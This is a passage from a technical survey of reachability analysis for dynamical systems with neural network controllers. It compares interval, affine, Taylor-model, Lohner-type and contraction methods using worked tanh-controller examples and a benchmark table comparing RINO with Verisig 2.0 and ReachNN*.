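If h₁ and h₂ are the network's derivatives with respect to position and velocity, the matrix for one step has the rows (1, 1) and (0.0075·sin(3x₁) + 0.0015h₁, 1 + 0.0015h₂). The network changes only the second row because the command acts only on the velocity.

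A discrete-time model can also take several steps per control step. The formula then uses the held Jacobian again, giving J(k+1) = f_x·J(k) + f_u·Dh(x(j))·J(j), where j is the last step at which the network received the state.

### Why the range of the command is not enough

Consider the plant x' = u with a controller that consists of a single tanh neuron, u = −tanh(x(τ_k)). The control step is 0.5 and x(0) lies in [0.4, 0.6]. After one control step,

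x(0.5) = x(0) − 0.5·tanh(x(0)).

Over the starting set, tanh lies in [0.3799, 0.5371]. If the program keeps only this range, it gets

[0.4, 0.6] − 0.5·[0.3799, 0.5371] = [0.1314, 0.4101].

The lower end of the interval result combines the smallest starting state with the strongest command, but the controller gives that command only at x(0) = 0.6. The exact expression increases with x(0), so evaluating it at the end points gives the exact image, [0.2100, 0.3315]. The interval result is 2.3 times as wide.

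Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, criticize earlier methods for bounding the possible commands first and then applying both extremes at every state. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) warns that such bounding can easily lose the controller's stabilizing effect. In the example, one control step shrinks the true set to 61% of its starting width, while the interval grows to 139%. The interval continues to grow at every step, as it did in the earlier loop with u = −0.5x.

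An affine form preserves the link. Write the starting state as 0.5 + 0.1ε₁. The best linear approximation of tanh on this range gives

tanh(x(0)) = 0.4603 + 0.0786ε₁ + 0.0018ε₂,

and after one control step

x(0.5) = 0.2698 + 0.0607ε₁ − 0.0009ε₂.

The coefficient of ε₁ falls from 0.1 to 0.0607 because the command depends on the same unknown as the state. The resulting range is [0.2082, 0.3315], only 1.5% wider than the exact image.

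The choice of line also affects the width of the enclosure. For tanh, Trapiello and colleagues use the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends of the range. They state that this choice minimizes the error term, but here it gives an error of 0.0074, four times that of the line above. The enclosure is still valid, but it widens to [0.2026, 0.3389].

Their own example shows where the unknowns in a loop come from. The system is x(k+1) = sin(x(k)) − u(k) + 0.1w(k), with x(0) = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and w in [−1, 1]. The plant's sine becomes 0.45 + 0.42ε₁ + 0.03ε₄, and the network's output becomes 0.1 + 0.2ε₁ − 0.1ε₂. Subtracting the output and adding the disturbance gives

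x(1) = 0.35 + 0.22ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ + 0.03ε₄ + 0.1ε₅.

Here ε₂ stands for the error in the network, ε₄ for the error in the sine, and ε₅ for the disturbance. The range is [−0.1, 0.8]. It would be [−0.5, 1.2] with separate ranges for the sine and the command.

The link also has to last longer than one calculation. Trapiello and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that updates at every second step of the model:

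x(1) = −x(0) + u(0),  x(2) = −x(1) + u(0).

If x(0) and u(0) both lie in [−1, 1], tracking each variable's range separately gives [−3, 3] for x(2). But u(0) is the same held command in both lines, so it cancels and x(2) = x(0). Using labeled unknowns preserves this cancellation and gives the exact range, [−1, 1].

Some methods keep each state linked to its command only within a step. Everett and colleagues do this by bounding the network between linear functions of its measurement and substituting these into a linear plant model to compute the next set. The next step starts from a new box or polytope, which doesn't retain how each state depends on the initial state. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) combines linear bounds on the network with bounds on the plant's derivatives with respect to the state, the command and the disturbance. This captures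 the first-order interaction between plant and network, the same cancellation that appears in f_x + f_u·Dh.

### The Jacobian over two control steps

For the tanh controller, f_x = 0, f_u = 1 and Dh = −s, where s = 1 − tanh²(x(τ_k)). The right-hand side of the sensitivity equation is constant during a control step, so J falls along a straight line:

J(0.5) = 1 − 0.5s.

Over the starting set, s lies in [0.7115, 0.8557], so J(0.5) lies in [0.5721, 0.6443]. The trajectory from the centre of that set reaches 0.2689. With a starting radius of 0.1, the mean-value method gives an outer approximation of [0.2045, 0.3334] and an inner approximation of [0.2118, 0.3261].

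Using J(t) in place of J(τ_k) would make these bounds wrong. The equation would become J' = −s·J, whose solution at the end of the step is e^(−0.5s). This value lies in [0.6519, 0.7007], which does not overlap the correct interval. The inner approximation would become [0.2038, 0.3341] and include states that the system cannot reach.

Replacing the sampled controller with a continuous one also changes the reachable set. The system x' = −tanh(x) takes the same starting set to [0.2466, 0.3772] after 0.5 seconds, while the sampled loop reaches states as low as 0.2100. A tight enclosure for the continuous controller would miss the lowest of these states. The difference shrinks as the control step gets shorter, but a proof for the continuous loop, such as immrax's proof for the cruise controller, does not automatically cover the sampled one.

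At the second sampling time the network reads a state in [0.2082, 0.3315]. The slope s now lies in [0.8976, 0.9579], so the second step multiplies the Jacobian by a factor in [0.5210, 0.5512]:

J(1) = (1 − 0.5s)·J(0.5), which lies in [0.2981, 0.3551].

The exact range is [0.2983, 0.3551]. The dependency problem can also affect this calculation, because J(0.5) appears once through the plant and once through the network. If the program treats the two occurrences as independent when it computes J(0.5) − 0.5s·J(0.5), it gets the wider interval [0.2636, 0.3874]. Factoring out J(0.5) avoids this widening, and affine forms reduce it when factoring is impractical.

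The centre run reaches 0.1376 after the second step.

| | After one control step | After two control steps |
|---|---|---|
| State, separate intervals | [0.1314, 0.4101] | [−0.0628, 0.3447] |
| State, affine form | [0.2082, 0.3315] | [0.1051, 0.1716] |
| State, mean-value outer | [0.2045, 0.3334] | [0.1021, 0.1732] |
| State, exact | [0.2100, 0.3315] | [0.1065, 0.1716] |
| State, mean-value inner | [0.2118, 0.3261] | [0.1079, 0.1674] |
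| Jacobian | [0.5721, 0.6443] | [0.2981, 0.3551] |

A constant disturbance w in [−0.01, 0.01] changes the dynamics to x' = u + w. The Jacobian column for w is exactly 0.5 after the first control step, as it would be without a controller. During the second step, the network corrects part of the disturbance's effect, so the column ends between 0.76 and 0.78 instead of at 1. The robust inner approximation at t = 1 is then [0.1157, 0.1596].

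A longer control step can make the inner approximation disappear. With T = 1.25, the factor 1 − 1.25s lies in [−0.070, 0.111], which contains 0. The derivative really is 0 for the start x(0) = 0.481, so tighter bounds would not exclude 0, and starts on either side of 0.481 can end in the same state. Runs of an ordinary differential equation x' = f(x) with a smooth f never merge, but runs of the sampled loop can, because the command depends on an earlier state. With a single state variable, each later Jacobian is a multiple of this one, so the inner approximation stays a point or empty from then on.

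### Plant and network in one representation

Goubault and Putot treat the network as one more nonlinear function and compose it with the plant's f. RINO then computes the flow of the composed system. At each sampling time, it propagates the affine forms of the state through the network's layers to get affine forms of the command, which it uses directly in the Taylor coefficients.

For the tanh controller, the flowpipe during the first control step is

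x(t) = 0.5 − 0.4603t + (0.1 − 0.0786t)ε₁ − 0.0018t·ε₂.

This expression uses the direct linear approximation of tanh. RINO's own formula would make the error term somewhat larger. The Jacobian comes from automatic differentiation of the same composition, so the activation functions must be differentiable. Goubault and Putot added the derivatives of these functions to their copy of FADBAD++ for this purpose.

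The plant's equation contains the state, the network's output u₁ = h(x(τ_k)), free control inputs u₂ and disturbances w. The state at the last sampling time τ_k determines u₁, so u₁ has no column of its own in the Jacobian and no quantifier in the definition of the robust reachable set. If u₁ were treated as a free input, the computation could use values that the network never outputs, and the inner approximation could then contain unreachable states.

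In RINO's configuration file, the user gives ranges for the inputs and lists the disturbances under "uncontrolled". The remaining inputs count as free controls. The user sets the control step and the Taylor step separately, and can also specify an offset and a scaling factor for the network's output. The sample configuration scales the output by 11, which also multiplies the network's derivatives by 11.

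Goubault and Putot's published experiments with neural controllers cover only ordinary reachable sets. They describe the extension to robust sets as straightforward.

Another option is to replace the true flow with a numerical integration formula rather than enclose it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, advance the plant by a fixed Runge–Kutta step and compose the result with the network. This turns one control period into a discrete-time map, but the guarantee applies to that map and not to the differential equation. For example, for x' = −x and a step of 0.5, the formula multiplies the state by 0.60677, while the true factor is 0.60653. Xie and Alanwar explain that adding a proven bound on the integration error at each step extends the guarantee to the true states at the sampling times. Covering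 the times in between requires a further enclosure.

### Delay, noise, memory and learned plants

In the sampled model, the network produces its command instantly. If the computation instead takes a known time δ, shorter than the control step, the plant continues with the previous command until τ_k + δ. The grid must also contain these switching times. Until the switch, the network term in the sensitivity equation uses Dh and J from the previous sampling time.

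In the tanh example, suppose δ = 0.1 and the command is 0 before the first switch. Then x(0.5) = x(0) − 0.4·tanh(x(0)), and the image moves from [0.2100, 0.3315] to [0.2480, 0.3852]. An analysis that ignores the delay would miss the upper part of this set.

An uncertain delay is harder because the jump no longer has a fixed place on the grid. For an outer approximation, the program can let the command take any value between the old one and the new one throughout the period when the switch may occur. This range includes commands the real controller never gives, so the method does not work for inner approximations, which require δ as a parameter with its own column in the Jacobian. The program can rescale time before and after the switch so that the jump always falls on a grid point. In the example, the column for δ at t = 0.5 is tanh(x(0)), because a longer delay postpones the correction.

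RINO's documentation lists constant delays only for a separate system type, while its settings for neural controllers apply to ordinary differential equations and discrete-time systems. Analyzing a system with both a neural controller and constant delays would therefore require extending the tool.

Sensor noise changes what the network reads from x(τ_k) to x(τ_k) + ν_k. Everett and colleagues include such noise in their linear plant model, together with noise that acts on the plant itself, and assume known limits for both. In an affine computation, each ν_k becomes a new unknown. Its column in the Jacobian is 0 until τ_k and grows during the next control step by

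N'(t) = f_x·N(t) + f_u·Dh(x(τ_k) + ν_k).

From the next sampling time on, the network also reacts to the change the noise caused, and the column follows the same equation as J. Over 50 control steps, each noisy sensor adds 50 columns. If the first measurement in the tanh example is off by up to 0.02, the exact image after one control step grows from [0.2100, 0.3315] to [0.2015, 0.3387]. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies Hamilton–Jacobi methods to uncertain state information instead.

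A feedforward network has no memory, so the same measurement always produces the same command. A recurrent network also has an internal state z, which it updates at each sampling time:

z_(k+1) = r(z_k, x(τ_k)),  u = h(z_(k+1)).

The program can add z to the plant's state as variables that change only at the sampling times. If Z_k is the derivative of z_k with respect to the starting state, then

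Z_(k+1) = r_z·Z_k + r_x·J(τ_k),

and the network term in the equation for J' becomes f_u·Dh(z_(k+1))·Z_(k+1). Each internal variable adds a row to the Jacobian, which can be expensive for a large recurrent network. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes for such loops. These are zonotopes in which some of the unknowns can take only the values −1 and 1, so a single object can describe a set with several separate parts.

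The plant model can itself be a neural network trained on measured data. The sensitivity equations stay the same, but f_x and f_u now come from that network's Jacobian. Shen and Chou's tool handles loops where both the plant and the controller are networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* also allows a learned plant in its discrete-time closed loop.

The guarantees then hold for the learned plant, which may behave differently from the real one. Shen and Chou suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model error, for example from conformal prediction, which estimates them statistically from held-out data. These bounds hold with a chosen probability, and so does the resulting enclosure. A program can add the error to f as a disturbance that varies over time. For an inner approximation, it must not treat the error as an input it can choose, because the result could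 then include states that the real plant reaches only if the error takes particular values.

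## What other methods bound the reachable set or its sensitivity?

Goubault and Putot enclose the reachable set and the Jacobian of the flow together. A few other methods also enclose both. Many more enclose the reachable set but bound only the derivatives of the vector field, or no derivatives at all. These often bound the reachable set more tightly or with less computation, but they usually provide no inner approximation.

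### The C1-Lohner algorithm and CAPD

Computer-assisted proofs about periodic orbits and chaos also need guaranteed bounds on the Jacobian of the flow. *C1 Lohner Algorithm* (Zgliczynski, 2002) shows how to get these bounds from Lohner's method for the state with little extra work. "C1" refers to the first derivatives.

In each time step, Lohner's method encloses the new states by

Φ(m) + remainder + A·(x − m).

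Here m is the centre of the current set, Φ is the Taylor polynomial for one step, and A encloses the partial derivatives of Φ over the set. This is the mean-value extension applied to a single step. Zgliczynski's idea was that A also encloses the polynomial part of the flow's Jacobian for that step, because differentiating the flow's Taylor polynomial gives the Taylor polynomial of its Jacobian. For x' = −x² and a step of 0.1, Φ(x) = x − 0.1x² + 0.01x³. Its derivative, 1 − 0.2x + 0.03x², is the polynomial part of the Jacobian found earlier. The algorithm only has to add a remainder and multiply the result by the Jacobian from the previous steps.

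The remainder requires a rough enclosure of the Jacobian during the step. Zgliczynski gets it from the *logarithmic norm* μ(A), also known as the matrix measure, which is the fastest relative rate at which the system x' = Ax can lengthen a vector. If μ(f_x) is at most l on the a priori enclosure of the state, the norm of the Jacobian is at most e^(lt) during the step. This bound is available whenever the state has an a priori enclosure. In the example x' = −x² with a step of 0.5, no interval passed the Picard test for the Jacobian. But f_x = −2x is at most −0.59 on the a priori enclosure, so |J| is at most 1, and substituting this bound into the variational equation once gives the valid but loose enclosure [−0.1, 1].

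To limit wrapping, the program stores the deviation x − m as B·r, where r is a box and the matrix B sets the directions of its sides. After a step, the deviation is A·B·r. The program chooses a new matrix C and computes the new box as (C⁻¹·A·B)·r, multiplying the matrices before applying them to r. If C is close to A·B, the box stays almost unchanged, but A·B can become very hard to invert accurately.

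Lohner therefore uses a QR factorisation, which writes A·B as the product of a matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a matrix that is zero below its diagonal. Taking C = Q makes the inverse easy to compute. For a 45-degree rotation, Q is the rotation itself, so Moore's rotating square keeps its width of 0.1.

The *doubleton*, the most accurate version Zgliczynski describes, represents uncertainty in the starting state separately from accumulated error. One matrix maps the starting box forward, and a second, rotated box encloses the errors from all the steps so far. This resembles an affine form that keeps its unknowns for the starting state and merges all its error terms into n new ones, where n is the number of state variables.

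Zgliczynski's algorithm uses a separate QR factorisation for the Jacobian. He also tried applying Lohner's method to the state and Jacobian as one system with n + n² variables, but could not complete any of his examples because the Jacobian's entries soon dominated the choice of directions and the bounds on the state became uselessly wide. He estimated that this combined approach would be about (n + 1)⁴ times slower for quadratic vector fields, a factor of 256 for three state variables. In his tests, his algorithm usually took less than twice as long as bounding the state alone at one order higher. He used it to prove that periodic orbits exist in the Rössler equations and in a 14-variable approximation of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

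Goubault and Putot treat the state and the Jacobian as one system. They use affine forms, which have no shared set of directions that the Jacobian could distort.

The algorithm is part of CAPD, a C++ library described in *CAPD::DynSys* (Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues, 2020). CAPD encloses derivatives with respect to both starting states and parameters. Kapela and colleagues consider a system with 80 state variables large, and warn that the starting set should not be too big or the integration time too long. *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) presents a different time-stepping method for the same task and reports that it is slightly faster, which matters mainly for proofs that need hundreds or thousands of CPU hours.

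CAPD can also enclose higher derivatives, using the algorithm in *C^r-Lohner algorithm* (Wilczak and Zgliczyński, 2007). Goubault and Putot's second-order extension needs these bounds for a flow. However, the number of equations grows quickly. With three state variables, the state and first derivatives take 12 equations, and adding the second derivatives raises this to 30. With 14 variables, the numbers are 210 and 1,680.

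*A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions* (Kapela and Zgliczyński, 2007) gives outer bounds on the reachable set under time-varying disturbances. The C1-Lohner algorithm can be applied to a system with a sampled neural controller by using the matrix A + B·Dh from the previous section. The algorithm can compute A and B for each control step, and Dh comes from a separate analysis of the network.

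### From the Jacobian to a ball or a box

Lagrangian reachtube methods use the Jacobian of the flow, J(t), to bound how far a ball of initial states can stretch. If the norm of J(t) is at most Λ over a starting ball of radius r, every run from that ball is within Λr of the run from the centre at time t. LRT-NG encloses J(t) with interval matrices, bounds their largest norm and uses that bound to build the new ball. With one state variable, this is the outer mean-value formula.

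With several variables, the result depends on how the program measures distance. For example, solutions of x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −4x₁ repeat every π seconds. After a quarter of this period, a disc of radius 0.1 becomes an ellipse with half-axes of 0.05 and 0.2, and the smallest disc around it has a radius of 0.2. Restarting from the enclosing disc every quarter period makes the radius 16 times too large after one period. If the program instead measures distance by √(4x₁² + x₂²), the distance between any two solutions stays constant, and an ellipse with matching proportions keeps its size. LRT-NG computes a suitable ellipsoid at each step and intersects it with an ordinary ball.

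The radius Λr depends only on the greatest stretching, so it gives no inner approximation, but the interval matrices that LRT-NG uses to compute Λ could give one. GoTube, a related tool, gives only statistical guarantees, as Shen and Chou point out.

Mixed monotonicity uses the signs of the Jacobian's entries. As with networks, if none of the derivatives of a component of the flow changes sign over the starting box, that component takes its extreme values at opposite corners, so two runs from those corners give its exact range. For x' = −x², the Jacobian at t = 0.5 lies in [0.4145, 0.4781], so it is positive, and the runs from 0.9 and 1.1 give the exact image [0.6207, 0.7097]. The mean-value formula gave a wider interval, [0.6186, 0.7150].

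TIRA, a Matlab toolbox, also applies this idea when the sign of a Jacobian entry is uncertain. Suppose the entry, the derivative of a component with respect to a starting variable x, lies in [−a, b] with a ≤ b. Adding ax to the component makes the sum increasing in x. TIRA therefore evaluates the component as if it were increasing in x, then widens the result at each end by a times the width of x's range.

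The tanh controller with a control step of 1.25 needs this correction because its Jacobian lies in [−0.070, 0.111], which contains both signs. The runs from 0.4 and 0.6 end at −0.0749 and −0.0713, and widening that interval by 0.070 × 0.2 at each end gives [−0.0889, −0.0573]. The mean-value formula gives a tighter interval, [−0.0888, −0.0665]. The exact image is about [−0.0778, −0.0713]. Mixed monotonicity works best when the signs of most Jacobian entries are certain.

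The method needs at most two runs per state variable and bounds on every entry of the Jacobian. TIRA can estimate these bounds by sampling or derive them with interval arithmetic. Only interval arithmetic can support a proof, which also requires rigorous error bounds on the corner runs.

### Bounding only the derivatives of the vector field

The variational equations track every entry of the Jacobian through time. Bounding how fast trajectories can separate at each moment takes less computation and requires only the vector field and its derivatives.

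The tool immrax treats the lower and upper ends of a box as the states of a system with 2n variables, called the *embedding system*. The upper end of xᵢ moves at the largest rate that fᵢ takes on the face of the box where xᵢ is at its upper end, so no trajectory can leave through that face. The lower end moves at the smallest rate on the opposite face. Solving the embedding system once gives a box that contains the reachable set at every time. If an increase in one variable never lowers the rate of another, the lower and upper corners of the box follow actual trajectories, and no smaller box would contain the reachable set.

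In other systems, the box wraps at every moment. For Moore's rotating system, the half-widths obey r₁' = r₂ and r₂' = r₁, so the box grows by a factor of e^(2π) per turn, the same factor that repeated boxing approached as the steps shrank. For the self-driving car with Kp = 2 and Kd = 3, the box grows roughly like e^(0.56t), a factor of about 17 after 5 seconds, even though all the runs converge. Changing coordinates solves the problem for the car because 2(x − 1) + v and (x − 1) + v evolve independently, and their ranges shrink like e^(−t) and e^(−2t).

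An embedding that uses linear bounds on the network preserves how the control input depends on the current state on each face, but not the dependence on the initial state.

Contraction analysis uses the logarithmic norm. If μ(f_x) is at most l throughout a convex region, the distance between two runs that stay there is at most e^(lt) times its initial value after time t. In the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. For the car this is 0.081, so the bound allows the runs to drift apart slowly. In the two coordinates above it is −1, which proves that every pair of runs converges. Much of the work in contraction analysis goes into finding a norm that makes μ(f_x) negative.

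The bounds can be very poor if the norm is unsuitable. According to Zgliczynski, algorithms based on logarithmic norms are faster than Lohner's for a single starting box, but their bounds are so loose that Lohner-type algorithms reach a required accuracy sooner. An early version of CAPD used logarithmic norms, and Kapela and colleagues describe it as slow and inefficient compared with the current version.

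In March 2026, Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a neural controller together with a second network that defines how distance is measured at each state. Their program computes an interval matrix that combines the closed-loop Jacobian f_x + f_u·Dh with this distance and its rate of change. If every matrix in the interval has a logarithmic norm of at most zero, all trajectories in the region approach each other at the chosen rate. An n × n interval matrix has up to 2^(n²) corner matrices, but a theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces the number to check to 2ⁿ, which for ten state variables is 1,024 instead of more than 10³⁰.

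They tested the method on a quadrotor with ten state variables. The verified region covers positions within 10 of the origin on each axis, velocities up to 5, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The method guarantees that two runs converge at a rate of 0.1 per second in the learned distance, which can differ from the ordinary distance by a factor between 1 and √50. The ordinary distance between the runs is therefore at most about 7.1·e^(−0.1t) times its initial value, and this bound takes about 20 seconds to fall below the initial distance.

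The proof covers runs only while they and the shortest paths between them stay inside the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that runs stay there, and in their simulations some runs left the region and came back. They also model the network as acting continuously, so the result does not cover a sampled controller.

### Following polynomials through the loop

Many tools for neural controllers do not bound the Jacobian of the flow, because proving safety requires only the reachable set. They represent the network's output as a polynomial in the state plus an error term, which retains more information about how the output depends on the state than a range of possible outputs does.

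ReachNN* evaluates the network on a grid of states and builds a Bernstein polynomial from the results. A bound on the network's Lipschitz constant limits the polynomial's error between grid points. ReachNN* then inserts the polynomial into the plant's equations, so the command remains a function of the state. The method works with any activation functions that keep the network Lipschitz and depends little on the network's internal structure. But a polynomial of degree d in each of n inputs needs (d + 1)ⁿ grid points, so the method suits controllers with few inputs.

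Bernstein polynomials also improve slowly as the degree rises. For tanh on [0.4, 0.6], the error is 0.0036 at degree one and 0.0018 at degree two. The parabola that matches tanh at the same three sample points has an error below 0.0001.

Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express pass Taylor models through the network layer by layer. Each neuron's value is represented as a polynomial in variables that describe the starting state, plus a remainder. The control input and the state share these variables, so their effects can cancel in the plant's equations.

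Verisig 2.0 is designed for smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid. It rewrites its Taylor models in better-scaled coordinates to slow the growth of their remainders, which serves a similar purpose to Lohner's rotated boxes. POLAR-Express also handles ReLU, which it approximates with single-variable Bernstein polynomials. It keeps earlier remainders symbolic for as long as possible so that linear maps do not wrap them in new boxes.

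CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. It replaces the plant's nonlinear terms with Taylor polynomials and each activation function with a polynomial, then adds bounds on the approximation errors. The state and command share unknowns, which preserves both linear and curved relations between them until order reduction merges some of the unknowns.

Shen and Chou developed DiffReach to run Taylor models on graphics processors, which work best with arrays of fixed size. Their models have only linear terms and, optionally, products of time with a state variable, so storage grows with n². They bound the network with CROWN, but require the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. The command is then a linear function of the same variables as the state, plus an interval. This keeps the linear part of the link between state and command, as affine forms do.

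POLAR carries its polynomials through the network, and Xie and Alanwar also describe it this way. It therefore does not fit Shen and Chou's description of earlier combinations of Taylor models and CROWN-style bounds, which they say typically pass only intervals between the plant and the network.

On a quadrotor model, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its bounds were much looser and became infinite in up to 95% of the tests. For a discrete-time neural model, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as CROWN applied across several steps at once, with slightly looser bounds. DiffReach analyzed 100 steps of a swarm of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor.

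The bounds on the swarm's positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges from 100,000 sampled runs. Samples underestimate the reachable set, so the average ratio to the true ranges is smaller.

A robot arm with ten joints was harder to bound. The computed horizontal range of the hand was 0.84 wide, compared with 0.48 in the samples, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced it only to 0.74. Longer runs were also harder. When Shen and Chou made the period five times as long for a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median volume among runs with finite bounds rose to 18.6 times the sampled volume. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced this ratio to 6.2 and lowered the share of runs with infinite bounds from 42% to 24%.

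Xie and Alanwar instead changed how the polynomials approximate each nonlinear function. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near its centre, and raising its degree helps only within a certain distance. For the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the denominator is 0 at the complex numbers x = ±iπ. The Taylor series around 0 therefore converges only for |x| below π, although the function is smooth for every real x. For tanh the limit is π/2. A Chebyshev polynomial fits the function over the whole interval and has no such limit. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], the largest errors are:

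| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

Xie and Alanwar mention that affine arithmetic already does something similar at degree one, because it chooses the best line over the whole range. Goubault and Putot use Taylor expansions only in time, so this limit does not affect how they bound a network's activation functions.

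The gain was much smaller in closed loops. Xie and Alanwar changed only the type of polynomial in their program and measured the largest starting set that each type could handle at degree 4. With Chebyshev polynomials, this set was 7 to 22% wider for a pendulum and two oscillators with nonlinear damping, 5% wider for a cruise controller with a tanh network, and 25 to 67% wider for a mass-and-rotor benchmark with tanh or sigmoid networks. Chebyshev polynomials made no difference for polynomial systems or a closed loop with a ReLU controller, and they did slightly worse on separate ReLU layers. Xie and Alanwar attribute the modest gains in closed loops to the limited number of terms in the polynomial zonotopes.

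A small improvement in the bounds can still determine whether a proof succeeds. For one of the damped oscillators, the Taylor bounds diverged at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev bounds did not diverge in any of the 100 steps and proved the safety requirement. These proofs cover the numerical integration formula, not the differential equation itself.

### Differentiating the bounds for training

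Some of these tools are "differentiable", meaning that they can differentiate the computed bounds with respect to the controller's weights, so that training can tighten the bounds. A tool can do this without enclosing the Jacobian of the flow.

The tanh example shows the difference if we write the controller as u = −k·tanh(x(τ_k)), where the weight k was 1 before. After one control step, the affine enclosure of the state has width 0.2 − 0.0768k. The derivative of this width with respect to k is −0.0768, so a training program would increase k to shrink the enclosure. The derivative of the state with respect to k is −0.5·tanh(x(0)), which lies between −0.269 and −0.189 over the starting set. Only this range bounds the sensitivity of the system. The derivative of the width describes the algorithm's output at a single value of k, and an ordinary floating-point value of it is accurate enough for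 training.

Shen and Chou add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the total width of the reachable sets. The resulting models and controllers performed slightly worse in normal operation, but their reachable sets were much tighter. In planning tests with large disturbances, planners that used these models and penalised large reachable sets succeeded more often than planners that did neither. Training changes the weights, so a proof has to use enclosures computed for the final weights.

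Harapanahalli and colleagues enclose the closed-loop Jacobian as part of their proof, and during training they differentiate the resulting bound with respect to the weights of both networks. If the loss reaches zero, the contraction condition holds for those weights.

### How the methods compare

In the table, n is the number of state variables. The last column shows whether the computed bounds are enough for the mean-value inner approximation.

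| Method | What it encloses | Smoothness required | Growth with n | Inner sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINO | states and flow Jacobian | differentiable plant and network | n Jacobian entries per uncertain quantity | yes |
| C1-Lohner, CAPD | states and flow Jacobian | smooth vector field | n² Jacobian entries | yes |
| LRT-NG | states, through the norm of the flow Jacobian | differentiable | n² Jacobian entries | from its interval matrices only |
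| TIRA | states, from bounds on the flow Jacobian | differentiable | n² bounds and up to 2n runs | if the bounds are guaranteed |
| immrax | states | Lipschitz | 2n equations | no |
| Contraction, as in the 2026 training method | distance between runs | differentiable | 2ⁿ matrix checks | no |
| ReachNN* | states | smooth plant, Lipschitz network | grid exponential in the network's inputs | no |
| Verisig 2.0 | states | smooth plant and network | number of polynomial terms | no |
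| POLAR-Express, CORA | states | smooth plant, smooth or ReLU network | number of polynomial terms | no |
| DiffReach | states | smooth plant, network that CROWN can bound | n² coefficients | no |
| Chebyshev polynomial zonotopes | states of a discrete-time map | little gain for ReLU or polynomials | number of polynomial terms | no |

The growth rates leave out the cost of splitting the starting set, which any of these methods may need.

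A tool that doesn't compute inner sets can still disprove safety by enclosing one unsafe run, as CORA does. But the methods in the table that enclose only states do not directly bound the robust range.

Inner approximations can also be computed backwards in time, by starting from a goal region and finding states from which every run reaches it, whatever the disturbances. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes inner and outer approximations of these backward sets for discrete-time systems with nonlinear plants and ReLU controllers. In the tanh example with k = 1, if the goal is to be in [0.2, 0.3] after one control step, the exact backward set is about [0.38, 0.55]. Any interval inside it is a valid inner approximation, so every state in that interval reaches the goal.

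## How tight and how fast are the bounds in practice?

In 2022 Goubault and Putot tested RINO against Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*, which compute only outer approximations. RINO was roughly 9 to 500 times as fast, and its sets were about as tight as those of Verisig 2.0 and tighter than those of ReachNN*. A test by another group a year later was less favourable to RINO, and some current tools analyze one of the same systems in a fraction of a second. RINO is still unusual among these tools in also computing inner approximations, but in the continuous-time tests these were empty for about two thirds of the state variables at the final time.

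### The program and its inputs

RINO is written in C++ and uses FILIB++ for interval arithmetic, in addition to the libraries FADBAD++ and aaflib. According to the documentation by Goubault and Putot, the user writes the system's equations as a C++ function and recompiles the program. RINO reads the network from a separate file in the format of Sherlock, an older verifier. A configuration file sets the starting ranges, the time step and the order of the Taylor expansion.

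The user can also tighten the bounds by having RINO split a starting range into pieces, but RINO can split only one variable's range at a time. Splitting several ranges at once, as some newer tools do, would need a script that calls RINO repeatedly.

### The 2022 comparison

The benchmarks came from the Verisig 2.0 test suite. B1 to B5 have two or three state variables. TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it, has four, and the adaptive cruise controller (ACC) has six. The networks are small. Those for TORA, B1 and B2 have three layers of 20 neurons, and the one for Mountain Car, which was not part of the timing comparison, has two layers of 200. The starting sets are narrow. In ACC, the lead car starts within a range of 1, compared with 20 in the 2026 competition.

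RINO used a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds throughout. For the other two tools, Goubault and Putot took the settings from Verisig 2.0's published package, where the maximum time step ranges from 0.001 to 0.02 seconds. All three ran in Docker on the same laptop, without a graphics processor.

The table gives RINO's running time, then the other tools' running times and interval widths divided by RINO's. A width ratio above 1 means that RINO's interval was narrower. Each width entry covers all the state variables at the final time.

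| Benchmark | RINO | Time, Verisig 2.0 | Time, ReachNN* | Width, Verisig 2.0 | Width, ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, tanh | 7.65 s | 501 | timed out | 0.66–1.10 | – |
| B1, tanh | 0.92 s | 89 | 85 | 0.85–2.88 | 1.45–4.94 |
| B1, sigmoid | 0.77 s | 105 | 87 | 1.12–1.41 | 2.28–4.42 |
| B2, sigmoid | 0.21 s | 78 | 122 | 0.60–2.63 | 4.09–5.14 |
| B3, tanh | 1.67 s | 58 | 82 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04–2.87 |
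| B3, sigmoid | 1.83 s | 55 | 76 | 0.98–0.99 | 1.77–10.4 |
| B4, tanh | 0.10 s | 188 | 215 | 1.02–1.09 | 1.31–8.96 |
| B4, sigmoid | 0.12 s | 154 | 174 | 1.02–1.08 | 1.32–9.09 |
| B5, tanh | 3.80 s | 365 | 8.9 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.93–8.26 |
| B5, sigmoid | 3.68 s | 360 | 9.0 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.93–14.4 |
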